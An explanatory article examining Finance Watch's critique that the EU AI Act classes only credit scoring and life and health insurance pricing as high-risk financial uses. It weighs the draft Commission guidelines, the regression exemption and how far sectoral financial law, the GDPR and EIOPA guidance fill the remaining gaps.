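# Finance Watch's critique of how the EU AI Act treats financial services

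## What the AI Act requires of financial firms

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The more harm a use of AI could do to people, the stricter the duties on the companies that build and use the system. The Act applies to banks and insurers as it does to other businesses, but they must also follow EU rules specific to finance, such as those on consumer credit, insurance distribution and investment services. These rules are known as sectoral financial law. There is disagreement about how to divide the regulation of AI between the Act and sectoral law, and Finance Watch, a non-profit association in Brussels, is one critic of the present division.

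Finance Watch grew out of a call by 22 Members of the European Parliament for a counterweight to financial industry lobbying. According to its *About us* page, the cross-party group made the call in July 2010, when the industry was swamping them with meeting requests as they worked on the laws that followed the financial crisis. The association registered under Belgian law in April 2011. *Financial inclusion and consumer rights in an AI world* (Norwood, 2026), a presentation by one of its advocacy officers, lists 17 staff and 110 civil society members, including consumer groups, trade unions, housing associations and academics. Finance Watch has no formal part in EU lawmaking, but it drafts proposals, answers consultations and meets policymakers (131 such meetings in 2016).

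Finance Watch objects that the AI Act puts strict duties on only two financial uses of AI: judging whether a person can and will repay a loan, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. For other retail financial services, from bank accounts to investment advice, the Act leaves consumers to rely on older financial laws, which Finance Watch believes mostly predate the wide use of AI and have considerable gaps. The association made this case in a March 2025 report by its chief economist, Thierry Philipponnat, which the blog post *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025) summarises. It did so again in a July 2025 report on retail finance, whose main demands appear in MLex's *Don't delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025).

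### Four tiers

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may put on the market only if they meet strict duties on data, documentation, oversight and risk management. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. Financial services come under the high-risk rules through Annex III. The third level covers a few kinds of system that have only transparency duties, and the fourth covers everything else. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the "vast majority" of AI systems face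 no requirements under the Act.

The Act can cover a system, such as a bank's chatbot, without classifying it as high-risk. The bans apply to the chatbot, and under Article 50 customers must be told that they are dealing with a machine. This disclosure duty took effect in August 2026, even though legislators had postponed the high-risk duties (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But the chatbot doesn't need a risk-management system or tests of its training data for bias unless it also scores the customers it talks to.

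Annex III of the Act contains only two entries written for finance. The bans and the disclosure duty also bind banks, and a bank that sorts job applications with AI is using a high-risk system from a different part of Annex III. Norwood writes on one slide that the Act "applies only to two financial-sector applications", which is wrong if read literally. Later in the presentation, Norwood recommends extending the scope of high-risk systems to all financial services, which shows that the slide refers to the two finance entries in Annex III.

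### The two financial entries

Both entries are in point 5 of Annex III, which covers access to essential services. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Point 5(c) covers systems for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons", but only for life and health insurance, and has no fraud exception.

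Point 5(b) covers only natural persons, meaning human beings, so it excludes tools that rate companies from their balance sheets. Sole traders are natural persons, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would still exclude a system that scores a small unincorporated business from business data alone. The draft would also exclude checks on owners who back their company's loan, on the ground that the company benefits from the credit, even though the owners' own finances are at stake.

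The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 58 of the preamble. They noted that a person can lose access to money, or to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, because of a credit score. Scoring systems may also perpetuate old patterns of discrimination by ethnic origin, gender, disability, age or sexual orientation, or create new ones. In life and health insurance, the legislators warned that AI systems can affect people's livelihoods and lead to financial exclusion. The recital also states that fraud detection systems, and the models banks and insurers use to calculate how much capital they must hold, should not count as high-risk.

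This argument is about people being excluded from things they need. Bad investment advice or an inflated car insurance premium does not fit it easily, which partly explains why the list is short. The Commission can change the list only through a delegated act (a legal instrument that amends details of a law) and under the conditions in Article 7.

### What high-risk status adds

If a lender buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the Act treats the software company as the provider, because it develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the lender as the deployer, because it uses the system. A lender that builds and uses its own system is both provider and deployer.

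The Act places most of the obligations on the provider. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life by identifying foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, reducing them, and testing the result. Under Article 10, the training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination. If past lending data contain few young borrowers or few recent immigrants, the provider has to notice the gap and deal with it. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically so that people can later trace how it behaved. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the habit of trusting its output, and overriding it or switching it off.

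Under Article 27 of the 2024 text, a lender that deploys a high-risk system must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using it. The lender must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, what harm could come to them, who will oversee the system and what the lender will do if harm occurs. For most Annex III uses, this duty applies only to public bodies and private firms that provide public services, but for points 5(b) and 5(c) it applies to every deployer. On this one duty, the Act is therefore stricter for banks and insurers than for most private companies.

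Article 86 gives customers the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for a clear explanation when the system's output leads to a decision that seriously affects them, such as a refused loan. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A customer whose motor insurer has used AI to double the premium has no such right under Article 86, because the pricing system is not high-risk.

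### Two ways out

Article 6(3) exempts even a system with a listed purpose if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares for an assessment. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies.

This exemption is narrow for financial firms because it excludes any system that performs profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. The European Commission's draft lists a person's economic situation, health and reliability among the typical subjects of profiling, so credit scoring very likely counts. A lender could use the exemption for software that sorts loan documents into folders, but not for software that ranks applicants. Under the draft's interpretation, human involvement alone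 never takes a system out of the high-risk tier, so adding a loan officer at the end of the process would not help.

The other exit is larger and more contested. The Act applies only to an "AI system", which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that, among other things, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Much credit scoring rests on a statistical method far older than the current wave of AI, logistic regression. In its basic form, the probability that a borrower defaults is

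p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

The x's are facts about the applicant, such as income or missed payments, and the b's are weights that the lender estimates from past borrowers' records. If such a model is not an AI system, the Act will not cover a lender's use of it to refuse mortgages.

Lenders pressed for such a distinction. In the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2023), seven industry associations asked legislators to separate AI from traditional techniques used in isolation. (The statement is dated January 2023 but mentions the political agreement on the Act "last December", so it was probably written in January 2024.) Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines on the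 definition. The report appeared the day before the guidelines came out on 6 February 2025. The Commission formally adopted them that July.

Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines is awkwardly worded. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". It adds that long use may be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, read this as a possible exemption for regression and called it potentially "hugely impactful", since lenders use these methods for scoring and insurers use them in life and health underwriting. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) disagreed, arguing that the exclusion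 concerns tools for faster computation and that regression that shapes decisions about people stays inside the Act, regardless of how long the technique has been in use.

The council's reading fits the text better. The guidelines illustrate the exclusion with examples from atmospheric physics and satellite bandwidth, none of which involves a decision about a person. They also describe supervised learning, a core AI technique, as learning from labelled examples and applying the result to new cases, as a lender does when it fits a regression to data on borrowers who did and did not repay. A bank could still cite the phrase about long use to argue the opposite. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter. If the banks' reading won, even the two uses that Finance Watch treats as covered would be only partly covered.

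### The draft guidelines of May 2026

For systems that do count as AI, the draft that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 gives the most detailed account of the two financial entries. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The draft still appeared to be the latest version in early December, so the details below may change.

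The European Commission's draft reads point 5(b), on credit, as covering any system that evaluates creditworthiness or produces a credit score, including a credit agency's score when another firm makes the decision. But it limits the entry to "essential" services: ordinary loans, mortgages, credit card limits, payment services and bank accounts. It excludes premium credit cards, margin lending for trading in securities, and "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans". The word "essential" comes from the heading of point 5, and point 5(b) itself contains no such limit. A provider relying on this limit must show the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, that its system is intended only for non-essential products.

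Pricing is another gap. A system that only sets the interest rate is not high-risk, even if it uses a credit score, but a system that does both scoring and pricing in one process is high-risk. It is unclear how separate a bank must keep the two, because elsewhere the draft treats linked systems as one when their joint output shapes a decision about a person. The draft also excludes from the high-risk category tools for personalised marketing, checking whether a product suits a customer, handling complaints, valuing collateral and monitoring existing loans. A fraud detector is excluded if its main purpose is to catch fraud, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. A capital model is excluded only if the bank does not also use it to score people.

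The draft covers each insurance product separately. The table shows how it treats an AI system that assesses individuals' risk or sets their premiums.

| Kind of insurance | High-risk under point 5(c)? |
|---|---|
| Life insurance | Yes |
| Health insurance, including accident and sickness cover | Yes, even where a public health system covers everyone |
| Private long-term care insurance | Yes |
| Credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies | Yes |
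| Personal pension products | Yes, in so far as they can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age |
| Insurance-based investment products | No |
| Motor, home and other non-life insurance | No |

AI used to handle claims also falls outside the high-risk category, even in health insurance. The European Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or deciding how much to pay, differs from assessing risk or setting a price, though it concedes that the outcome "might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance". An AI system that rejects the bill for an operation would therefore not be high-risk, even though one that sets the premium for the same policy would be. Norwood lists unfair denial of claims among the risks to consumers.

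Systems already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply need not comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For Annex III systems, the rules now start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A bank that installs a new scoring model in November 2027 can therefore keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties unless it significantly changes the design.

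## The case for classing all retail financial services as high-risk

Finance Watch has worded its main demand in three ways. In March 2025 it wanted to expand the AI Act "to cover all financial services", according to *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. In July 2025 it asked legislators to designate AI used in "all retail financial services" as high-risk, as quoted by MLex. In March 2026 Norwood asked legislators to extend the high-risk category to "all financial services".

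Read literally, the March 2025 wording is a request for something that already exists, because the bans and the disclosure duty already bind banks and insurers. Norwood's "applies only" slide leaves out the same rules. The March 2026 wording would go furthest because it would also cover wholesale finance, such as loans to large companies and trading between banks. Norwood probably didn't intend that, because the presentation is about consumers throughout. The July 2025 wording is the most exact. It would put strict duties on AI in accounts, payments, loans, insurance, investments and advice sold to individuals.

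Norwood lists the uses of AI, the risks to consumers and the demands separately, but together they form an argument. Financial firms use AI across retail finance, well beyond credit scoring and life and health insurance. The other uses can hurt consumers as badly as those on the high-risk list. Uses that can do similar harm should carry similar safeguards, so the list is too short. The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but some are better supported than others.

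### How widely firms use AI

Norwood says that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers in the EU use AI, citing the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU. According to EIOPA's *Scaling AI in insurance* (2025), the figures come from the agency's 2024 report on digitalisation, so they were about two years old when Norwood presented them. EIOPA added that many more insurers planned to adopt AI within three years, so the true shares are probably higher now.

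The percentages count every insurer that uses AI, whatever the purpose, so one that uses it to set every premium counts the same as one that uses it to sort the post. They are still a problem for the Act's drafters, because AI appears to be more common in non-life insurance, which Annex III mostly leaves out. The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because EU insurance law classes accident and sickness cover as non-life, so some of the 50% may be health insurers whose pricing systems are already high-risk.

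EIOPA has since surveyed insurers about generative AI. Preliminary results from September 2025 suggested that insurers were adopting it rapidly, especially for back-office work such as summarising documents and helping programmers. This growth lends little support to Finance Watch's case, because such tools are seldom used to make decisions about customers.

Outside insurance, Luxembourg's central bank (BCL) and financial supervisor (CSSF) jointly surveyed institutions in June 2024 and published the results as *Thematic Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The survey covered more than 460 institutions, according to *Artificial intelligence in finance*, a summary by ABBL, the country's bankers' association. The consultancy Damalion reports that the institutions named 158 uses of AI, about one for every three institutions, and that 59% were in production. Checks for money laundering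 and fraud were the largest group at 18%, followed by process automation at 15%. Product recommendations and customer insights made up 8% each. Luxembourg specialises in investment funds, so the survey is a poor guide to high-street banking elsewhere. The figures show that firms use AI well beyond the two listed purposes, but they don't measure how often it decides what happens to a consumer.

### The unlisted uses and their harms

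Norwood names six common uses of AI. Annex III covers credit assessment and part of insurance pricing, but not identity checks on new customers, the pricing of non-life insurance, claims handling, automated investment advice or chatbots.

Identity checks are the best argument for a longer list of high-risk uses. A bank must establish who a new customer is and whether the person might be laundering money. If an AI system flags someone because their papers are unusual or their address history is short, the bank may refuse the account, leaving that person financially excluded. The European Commission's draft guidelines count a bank account as an essential service. But point 5(b) applies only to systems that assess credit, and the Commission acknowledges in a footnote that banks do not necessarily assess credit before opening an account. The Commission also excludes money-laundering checks unless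 they double as a credit assessment. A person can therefore be denied an essential service because of a system that is not subject to the Act's high-risk requirements.

Some people in the EU have trouble getting bank accounts. The European Banking Authority's 2024/25 report on consumer trends ranked "unwarranted de-risking", in which banks turn away or drop customers they regard as risky, as the third most significant consumer issue, according to The Paypers' *EBA’s report highlights key issues impacting EU consumers*. The problem mostly affects migrants, refugees, homeless people, cross-border workers and people with little financial history. This does not show that AI is excluding them, because a clerk with a rigid checklist could refuse the same people. One could infer that an AI system trained on those refusals might repeat them faster and more consistently.

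Finance Watch fears unfair price discrimination in non-life insurance. A motor insurer's model may set higher prices in certain postcodes, and postcode may be a proxy for ethnic origin. Drivers cannot go without cover, because EU law makes liability insurance compulsory for cars. Finance Watch also objects to price optimisation, which means setting prices by how much a customer will tolerate.

In claims handling, the feared harm is unfair denial. Someone whose claim is denied has already paid the premiums and cannot take the same loss to another insurer, which arguably leaves them more exposed than a person shopping for a policy. EIOPA seems to see the two situations as comparable, since it describes uses that affect "customer access to products or claims outcomes" as high-impact. Annex III, however, covers some access decisions but no claims decisions.

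Automated investment advice could lead to mis-selling, meaning the sale of products that don't suit the buyer. BETTER FINANCE (2024), which represents retail investors, told the European Commission that AI can make complex services look simple, and asked for clear explanations of how automated advisers reach their decisions. The argument is weaker for chatbots because many only answer routine questions, but one that misstates what a policy excludes could cause a mis-sale, and one that handles complaints badly could keep a customer from redress. The Commission's draft leaves out of the high-risk class assistants that show loan applicants how their answers may affect the chance of approval. A faulty assistant could put people off applying at all, and the lender would have no refusal on record.

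There is little evidence that AI has already done this damage. Norwood presents the harms as risks and cites no cases or counts, and EIOPA also writes of "potential discrimination and bias". The claim of comparable harm therefore rests mainly on how the systems work. This is a weakness, but legislators also argued partly from what such systems "may" do when they put credit scoring on the list.

### One household's applications

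Suppose a couple applies for a €250,000 mortgage, buys life insurance to go with it, insures a car and asks an automated adviser where to put their savings. Each firm uses AI. The table shows how the Commission's draft applies to each decision.

| Decision | High-risk safeguards? |
|---|---|
| Whether the couple pass the bank's identity and money-laundering checks | No, unless the system also assesses credit |
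| Whether the bank grants the mortgage | Yes |
| What interest rate they pay | No, if a separate system sets it |
| What their future home is worth as security | No |
| Whether they get life cover, and at what premium | Yes |
| What they pay for car insurance | No |
| Whether the car insurer pays a claim | No |
| Which funds the adviser recommends | No |

The oddest result is the treatment of the interest rate. Over 25 years, a rate of 4.5% instead of 3.5% would cost the couple about €138 more a month, or roughly €41,000 in total. None of the high-risk duties would apply to the system that chose the rate, but all of them would apply to the one that set the couple's life insurance premium, which is probably a far smaller sum. The couple would have some indirect protection if the rate depended on a credit score, because the scoring system would have to meet the high-risk standards.

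Similarly, a system that assessed a consumer for a personal pension product could be high-risk, but an automated adviser that recommended funds for the same savings would not be. The high-risk duties do not yet apply even to the systems in the "yes" rows.

### Objections

Defenders of the short list can answer that the test was access to necessities, not the size of a loss. Under the Commission's draft, a service is essential if exclusion from it would affect someone's life, health, livelihood or participation in society about as much as losing housing, electricity or telecommunications. By that test, refusing a couple a mortgage is more serious than overcharging them for one, because refusal may leave them without a home.

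This is a good reason to leave out share trading and loans for buying securities, but not to leave out checks on people who want a bank account or decisions on health insurance claims, because the Commission treats bank accounts and private health insurance as essential. Car insurance is harder to classify. An unaffordable premium threatens the livelihood of someone who can reach work only by car, but may be a nuisance to someone in a city with good trains. The essential-services test therefore supports extending the present list, but not to all of retail finance.

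Another objection is cost. EIOPA says that the AI Act "adds a new compliance layer" for insurers that already follow several complex sets of rules, and that poor coordination could burden smaller firms in particular. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) makes a similar point about banks, whose models already face stringent rules. Neither point justifies drawing the line where it is, since mortgage lending and life insurance are also heavily regulated and legislators listed them as high-risk anyway. EIOPA also does not quantify the extra burden, so it is hard to weigh against the harm.

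The politics currently favour the objectors. On 25 November 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI in finance that aimed to avoid over-regulation and described the two listed uses as priorities, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). Parliament also asked for practical guidance on how existing financial law applies to AI, according to its summary, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*. The resolution is not binding, but Parliament would have to approve any change to the Act's text. The Commission "resisted pressure to read the high-risk perimeter expansively" in its draft guidelines, according to *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, an article by the Irish law firm William Fry.

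In its *Response to Consultation*, Finance Watch told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that voluntary good practice "will be insufficient" to protect consumers and financial stability. This is an argument against the alternative of leaving the matter to firms, but it does not address EIOPA's position that supervisors should apply existing binding law to the unlisted uses.

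As worded, the demand could also be criticised for covering harmless tools. Annex III lists high-risk uses by purpose, such as evaluating creditworthiness, while Finance Watch's demand covers a whole sector. It would arguably include a program that tells customers when a branch opens, since that is AI used in providing a retail financial service.

The exemption in Article 6(3) for narrow procedural tasks would solve part of this problem. Providers would still have to document their reasons and register their systems, which could mean a lot of paperwork for trivial software across all of retail finance. Many fraud detectors could not use the exemption because they profile customers. Unless the new entry had its own exception for fraud detection, it would undo the legislators' decision to keep fraud detection out of the high-risk category.

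A narrower entry would avoid most of these difficulties. It could cover systems that decide whether a person may open or keep a bank account, or whether an insurer pays a claim. In July 2025 Finance Watch also asked for separate rules on risks that "cannot be adequately addressed in the AI Act", so it does not expect high-risk status to solve everything.

### How the list could grow

The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so a supervisor cannot add claims handling by analogy with pricing. The Commission can add uses through a delegated act, but Parliament or the Council, the body of national ministers, can block it. Article 7, reproduced in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two conditions for adding a use. The use must fall within one of the eight areas already in Annex III, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights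 must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

The relevant area for most of finance is "access to and enjoyment of" essential services, which limits what the Commission could do by itself.

- Checks on people opening a bank account would fit, given that the Commission already calls the account essential.
- Health insurance claims would fit too, because the area covers the enjoyment of a service as well as access to it.
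- Car insurance is arguable. The draft mentions transport as a possible essential service, and the Commission would have to decide whether compulsory cover for drivers belongs with it.
- Automated investment advice would probably fail, since the draft says that buying securities is not essential.
- A chatbot could qualify only if it affected someone's access to an essential service or their use of it.

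A delegated act therefore cannot meet Finance Watch's full demand. That would require an amendment to the AI Act, which the Commission would have to propose and Parliament and the Council would have to approve.

The Commission must consider eleven criteria when judging the level of risk. Several support Finance Watch's case, including whether people can realistically opt out, how unequal the parties are and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. An applicant for a bank account cannot skip the identity check and knows far less about it than the bank does. The Commission must also consider harm that has already occurred, but "significant concerns" can also count, for instance when people have submitted documented allegations to national authorities. Consumer groups could strengthen the case by collecting complaints about refused accounts and rejected claims and establishing whether AI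 was involved.

The Commission reviews the listed uses every year under Article 112(1), as it notes in the general part of its draft, but it does not have to add any. The 2024 text of Article 112 also requires a report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new or wider areas. That report could recommend an area broad enough to cover investment advice, but legislators would still have to create it. Article 7 also allows the Commission to remove uses that no longer pose significant risks.

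Two of the eleven criteria could count against adding a system to the high-risk list. The Commission must weigh the system's benefits, which are considerable for one that catches money launderers. It must also consider how far existing EU law prevents the harm or gives people effective redress other than claims for damages. For bank accounts, insurance claims and investment advice, this depends largely on sectoral financial law.

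## Whether existing financial law fills the gap

Defenders of the short high-risk list say other laws already govern how banks, insurers and investment firms use AI. In a November 2025 resolution, the European Parliament called sectoral law "mainly sufficient to cover AI deployment in its current form" and warned that more legislation would add complexity and could deprive the sector of AI's benefits. A footnote lists ten laws that firms already follow, on matters from bank capital to payment services. Finance Watch replies that most such laws are too old to deal with AI.

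### Where the Act relies on financial law

The AI Act partly supports Parliament's position. Under Article 17, the provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and maintaining the product. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model meets most of this duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Under Article 26, a bank that only uses such a model meets its monitoring duty by following the same rules, and it can keep the system's logs with its other regulatory records.

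Article 17 limits this allowance by still requiring banks to meet the Act's own rules on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Financial law also does not replace the duties on representative data and human oversight. Legislators therefore seem to have trusted financial law to govern how firms organise themselves but not how they test models for bias. This weakens the argument that financial law is enough for car insurance or claims handling, where the Act's data rules do not apply.

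Parliament complained that the two sets of rules still overlap and that firms lack guidance on how they interact. The European Banking Authority (EBA) had examined this in 2025 by mapping the Act against banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and considered the Act complementary to the sector's own rules, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* (2025). The EBA's factsheet does not bind banks. Its findings address the industry's worry about conflicting duties better than Finance Watch's critique, since two sets of rules can be compatible and still leave gaps. The mapping also used the 2008 Consumer Credit Directive, which a newer directive has since replaced.

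### Old laws and new tools

Norwood says that existing sectoral laws date from "before AI systems even existed or were widely used", and that only two were drafted with AI in mind. "Before AI systems even existed" goes too far, because financial firms have used machine learning for a long time, as Parliament notes. But it is fair to say that the laws predate the wide use of AI, since nine of the ten in Parliament's footnote date from 2016 or earlier, and neither of Norwood's two exceptions is among them. EIOPA concedes much the same about insurance in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which interprets the law for systems that were "either non-existent or not widely used" when legislators approved it.

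Existing rules can still cover AI. Article 17 of the Insurance Distribution Directive requires sellers of insurance to act honestly, fairly and in the customer's best interests, whether a clerk or a model sets the price. In one respect, insurance law is broader than the AI Act. EIOPA points out that insurers must manage the risks of their mathematical models whether or not the models count as AI, so they have this duty even if logistic regression is not classed as AI.

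The older laws lack detail. A driver who gets a high quote cannot point to a clause that lists the data an insurer may use or entitles them to have a person review the price. Norwood's two exceptions show what such clauses can look like.

### The two newer laws

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Under Article 18, lenders may judge whether someone can repay using only information that is relevant, accurate and proportionate to the loan, such as income, spending and existing debts. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

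If a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower can ask for human intervention. Someone at the lender must then explain the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision, but the lender does not have to change the decision.

The law on distance marketing, Directive (EU) 2023/2673, covers financial services sold online or by telephone and was due to apply from 19 June 2026. A customer dealing with a chatbot or an automated adviser can ask for a human before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. This right to talk to someone is weaker than a right to have a decision reviewed. Where a sector's own law already regulates the information or explanations that customers must get, that law generally takes precedence over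 the directive. Insurance and investment services have such laws, so customers may lack the newer protection where the older law doesn't mention AI.

Norwood wants to extend the credit directive's approach to the Insurance Distribution Directive and MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services. Both would specify which kinds of data AI systems may collect and use, including for training and testing. Customers would also gain a right to human review, modelled on the one in the credit rules. According to ABBL, Finance Watch's July 2025 report also proposes data rules and human intervention.

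An independent analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) supports Finance Watch's diagnosis in investment services. It found a "worrying regulatory gap" between the AI Act and MiFID II, and called for radical reform of MiFID II.

Data rules for insurance would be harder to write than those for credit. A lender doesn't need medical records, but a health insurer can hardly price a policy without them, and EIOPA notes that some insurance requires the customer's age. Legislators would therefore have to work product by product. They could sensibly start by listing, for each law, the AI-driven decisions where it neither limits the data used nor gives customers a right to a review. Parliament asked for something close to this in its resolution, which calls for continuous monitoring of "duplications or deficiencies" in financial law. That request is slightly at odds with its warning against additional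 legislation.

### Data protection and the Court of Justice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to every use of personal data in finance, whatever tier of the AI Act a system falls into. Companies may collect data only for a stated purpose, must keep them accurate, and may use only what is relevant and necessary for that purpose. Norwood objects that the GDPR does not specify which data are relevant to which financial decision. Suppose a car insurer notices that people who ask for quotes late at night make more claims. The insurer can cite this correlation to justify using the time of the request to set premiums, and the customer can answer that it has nothing to do with driving. A regulator would have to settle the dispute by applying the GDPR's general standard.

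The GDPR is a general law and could not list the right data for every industry, so the omission is more a reason for sectoral rules than a flaw in the GDPR. The credit directive excludes social networks as a source of data, which shows that legislators can write such rules.

The GDPR protects people from automated decisions more strongly than Norwood's slides suggest. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

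In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score, and it gave her only general information. The Court rejected the argument, previously made by credit agencies, that they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. Accepting it would have let the agency deny making any decision while the lender claimed not to know how the score was produced.

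In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court considered how much a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such an assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, so that she could understand how her data had affected the result. Giving her only the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

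These rulings interpret binding law, so national courts must follow them and companies across the EU must adapt. They meet much of the demand for human review, and their reasoning extends beyond credit. If a bank's AI system refuses someone an account without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 probably applies even though the system is not high-risk.

The gaps are limited. A bank can avoid Article 22 if an employee genuinely makes the decision with the model's help. The credit directive is broader and covers any assessment that "involves" automated processing. It is also unclear whether an inflated premium affects a person seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. Both rulings help customers after a decision has been made, while Article 10 of the AI Act is meant to make companies find bias before they sell the system.

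### Price optimisation

Norwood wants to ban price optimisation, the practice of charging customers what they will tolerate. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each have expected claims of €400 a year, and each costs the insurer another €100 to serve. Anna compares quotes every year, while Ben usually lets his policy renew. The insurer's model estimates how likely each customer is to accept each of two possible premiums.

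| Driver and premium | Profit if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, €550 | €50 | 80% | €40 |
| Anna, €700 | €200 | 10% | €20 |
| Ben, €550 | €50 | 95% | €47.50 |
| Ben, €700 | €200 | 85% | €170 |

The expected profit is the margin multiplied by the chance that the customer accepts the quote. It is highest when the insurer charges Anna €550 and Ben €700, so Ben pays 27% more for the same risk. An ordinary logistic regression could estimate the chance of acceptance in the same way that it estimates the chance of a loan default, so the calculation doesn't require a black-box model.

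Existing law only partly constrains this. Discrimination law helps Ben if the model works as a proxy for a trait such as his ethnic origin, but not if it detects only that he is busy or trusting. The GDPR might stop the insurer from using some of the data. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers in all sectors, bans misleading and aggressive selling, but an insurer that openly quotes €700 has not obviously misled anyone.

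The best argument that the law already covers Ben comes from EIOPA, which issued a supervisory statement on differential pricing in 2023. The statement is aimed mainly at insurers that keep raising premiums at renewal for customers who are unlikely to leave. According to EIOPA's 2025 opinion, it outlines practices that breach the duty to treat customers fairly, so some price optimisation is arguably unlawful today. But the statement is guidance for supervisors and is not itself a ban that Ben could cite. The opinion's annex also describes a fairness measure under which everyone with the same risk profile pays the same premium for the same product. Anna's and Ben's premiums would fail that test, but EIOPA offers it as an illustration, and insurers may choose another measure.

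Norwood would put the ban in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. This would give consumers a clearer rule, but the directive covers shops and airlines as well as insurers, so legislators would have to distinguish price optimisation from student discounts and ordinary haggling. A ban could also hurt Anna, because an insurer that had to charge both drivers the same might settle on a price above €550. Whether that would be fairer depends on whether one thinks careful shoppers should benefit at the expense of loyal customers, a question Norwood's presentation does not discuss.

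### What EIOPA has told supervisors and legislators

EIOPA's opinion of August 2025 is the most thorough attempt to show that existing law can handle the unlisted uses. It covers only insurance systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as those for car insurance pricing and claims. Under the opinion, an insurer should first assess how much harm a system could do, considering factors such as how many vulnerable customers it affects and whether the insurance is compulsory. It should then take proportionate measures, including human oversight, record keeping, reasonable efforts to remove bias and, when a customer asks, a plain explanation of how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them.

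On paper, this comes close to what the Act requires of high-risk systems. Finance Watch can fairly object that the opinion is addressed to national supervisors and sets no new requirements. Only the laws behind it bind firms, and some of those serve a different purpose. For example, EIOPA bases its advice on data quality partly on Article 82 of Solvency II, the law on insurers' financial soundness. That article requires good data for calculating how much an insurer must set aside for future claims. A supervisor could have trouble using it against an insurer whose reserves are correct but whose prices are biased. The duty of fairness would be a better basis, but it is much vaguer. EIOPA plans to look at how supervisors work in this area in August 2027, two years after the opinion was published.

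EIOPA may have become less confident that existing law covers AI in insurance sales. According to the newsletter *EIOPA flags AI gaps in insurance distribution*, it now signals that the Insurance Distribution Directive's technology-neutral wording leaves gaps. Article 10 requires distributors to have suitable knowledge, skills and good repute, which a chatbot cannot have. The problem is mostly still to come, since 75% of insurers' customer-facing uses of generative AI were at the proof-of-concept stage. But a supervisor is now raising a concern close to Norwood's point about old laws.

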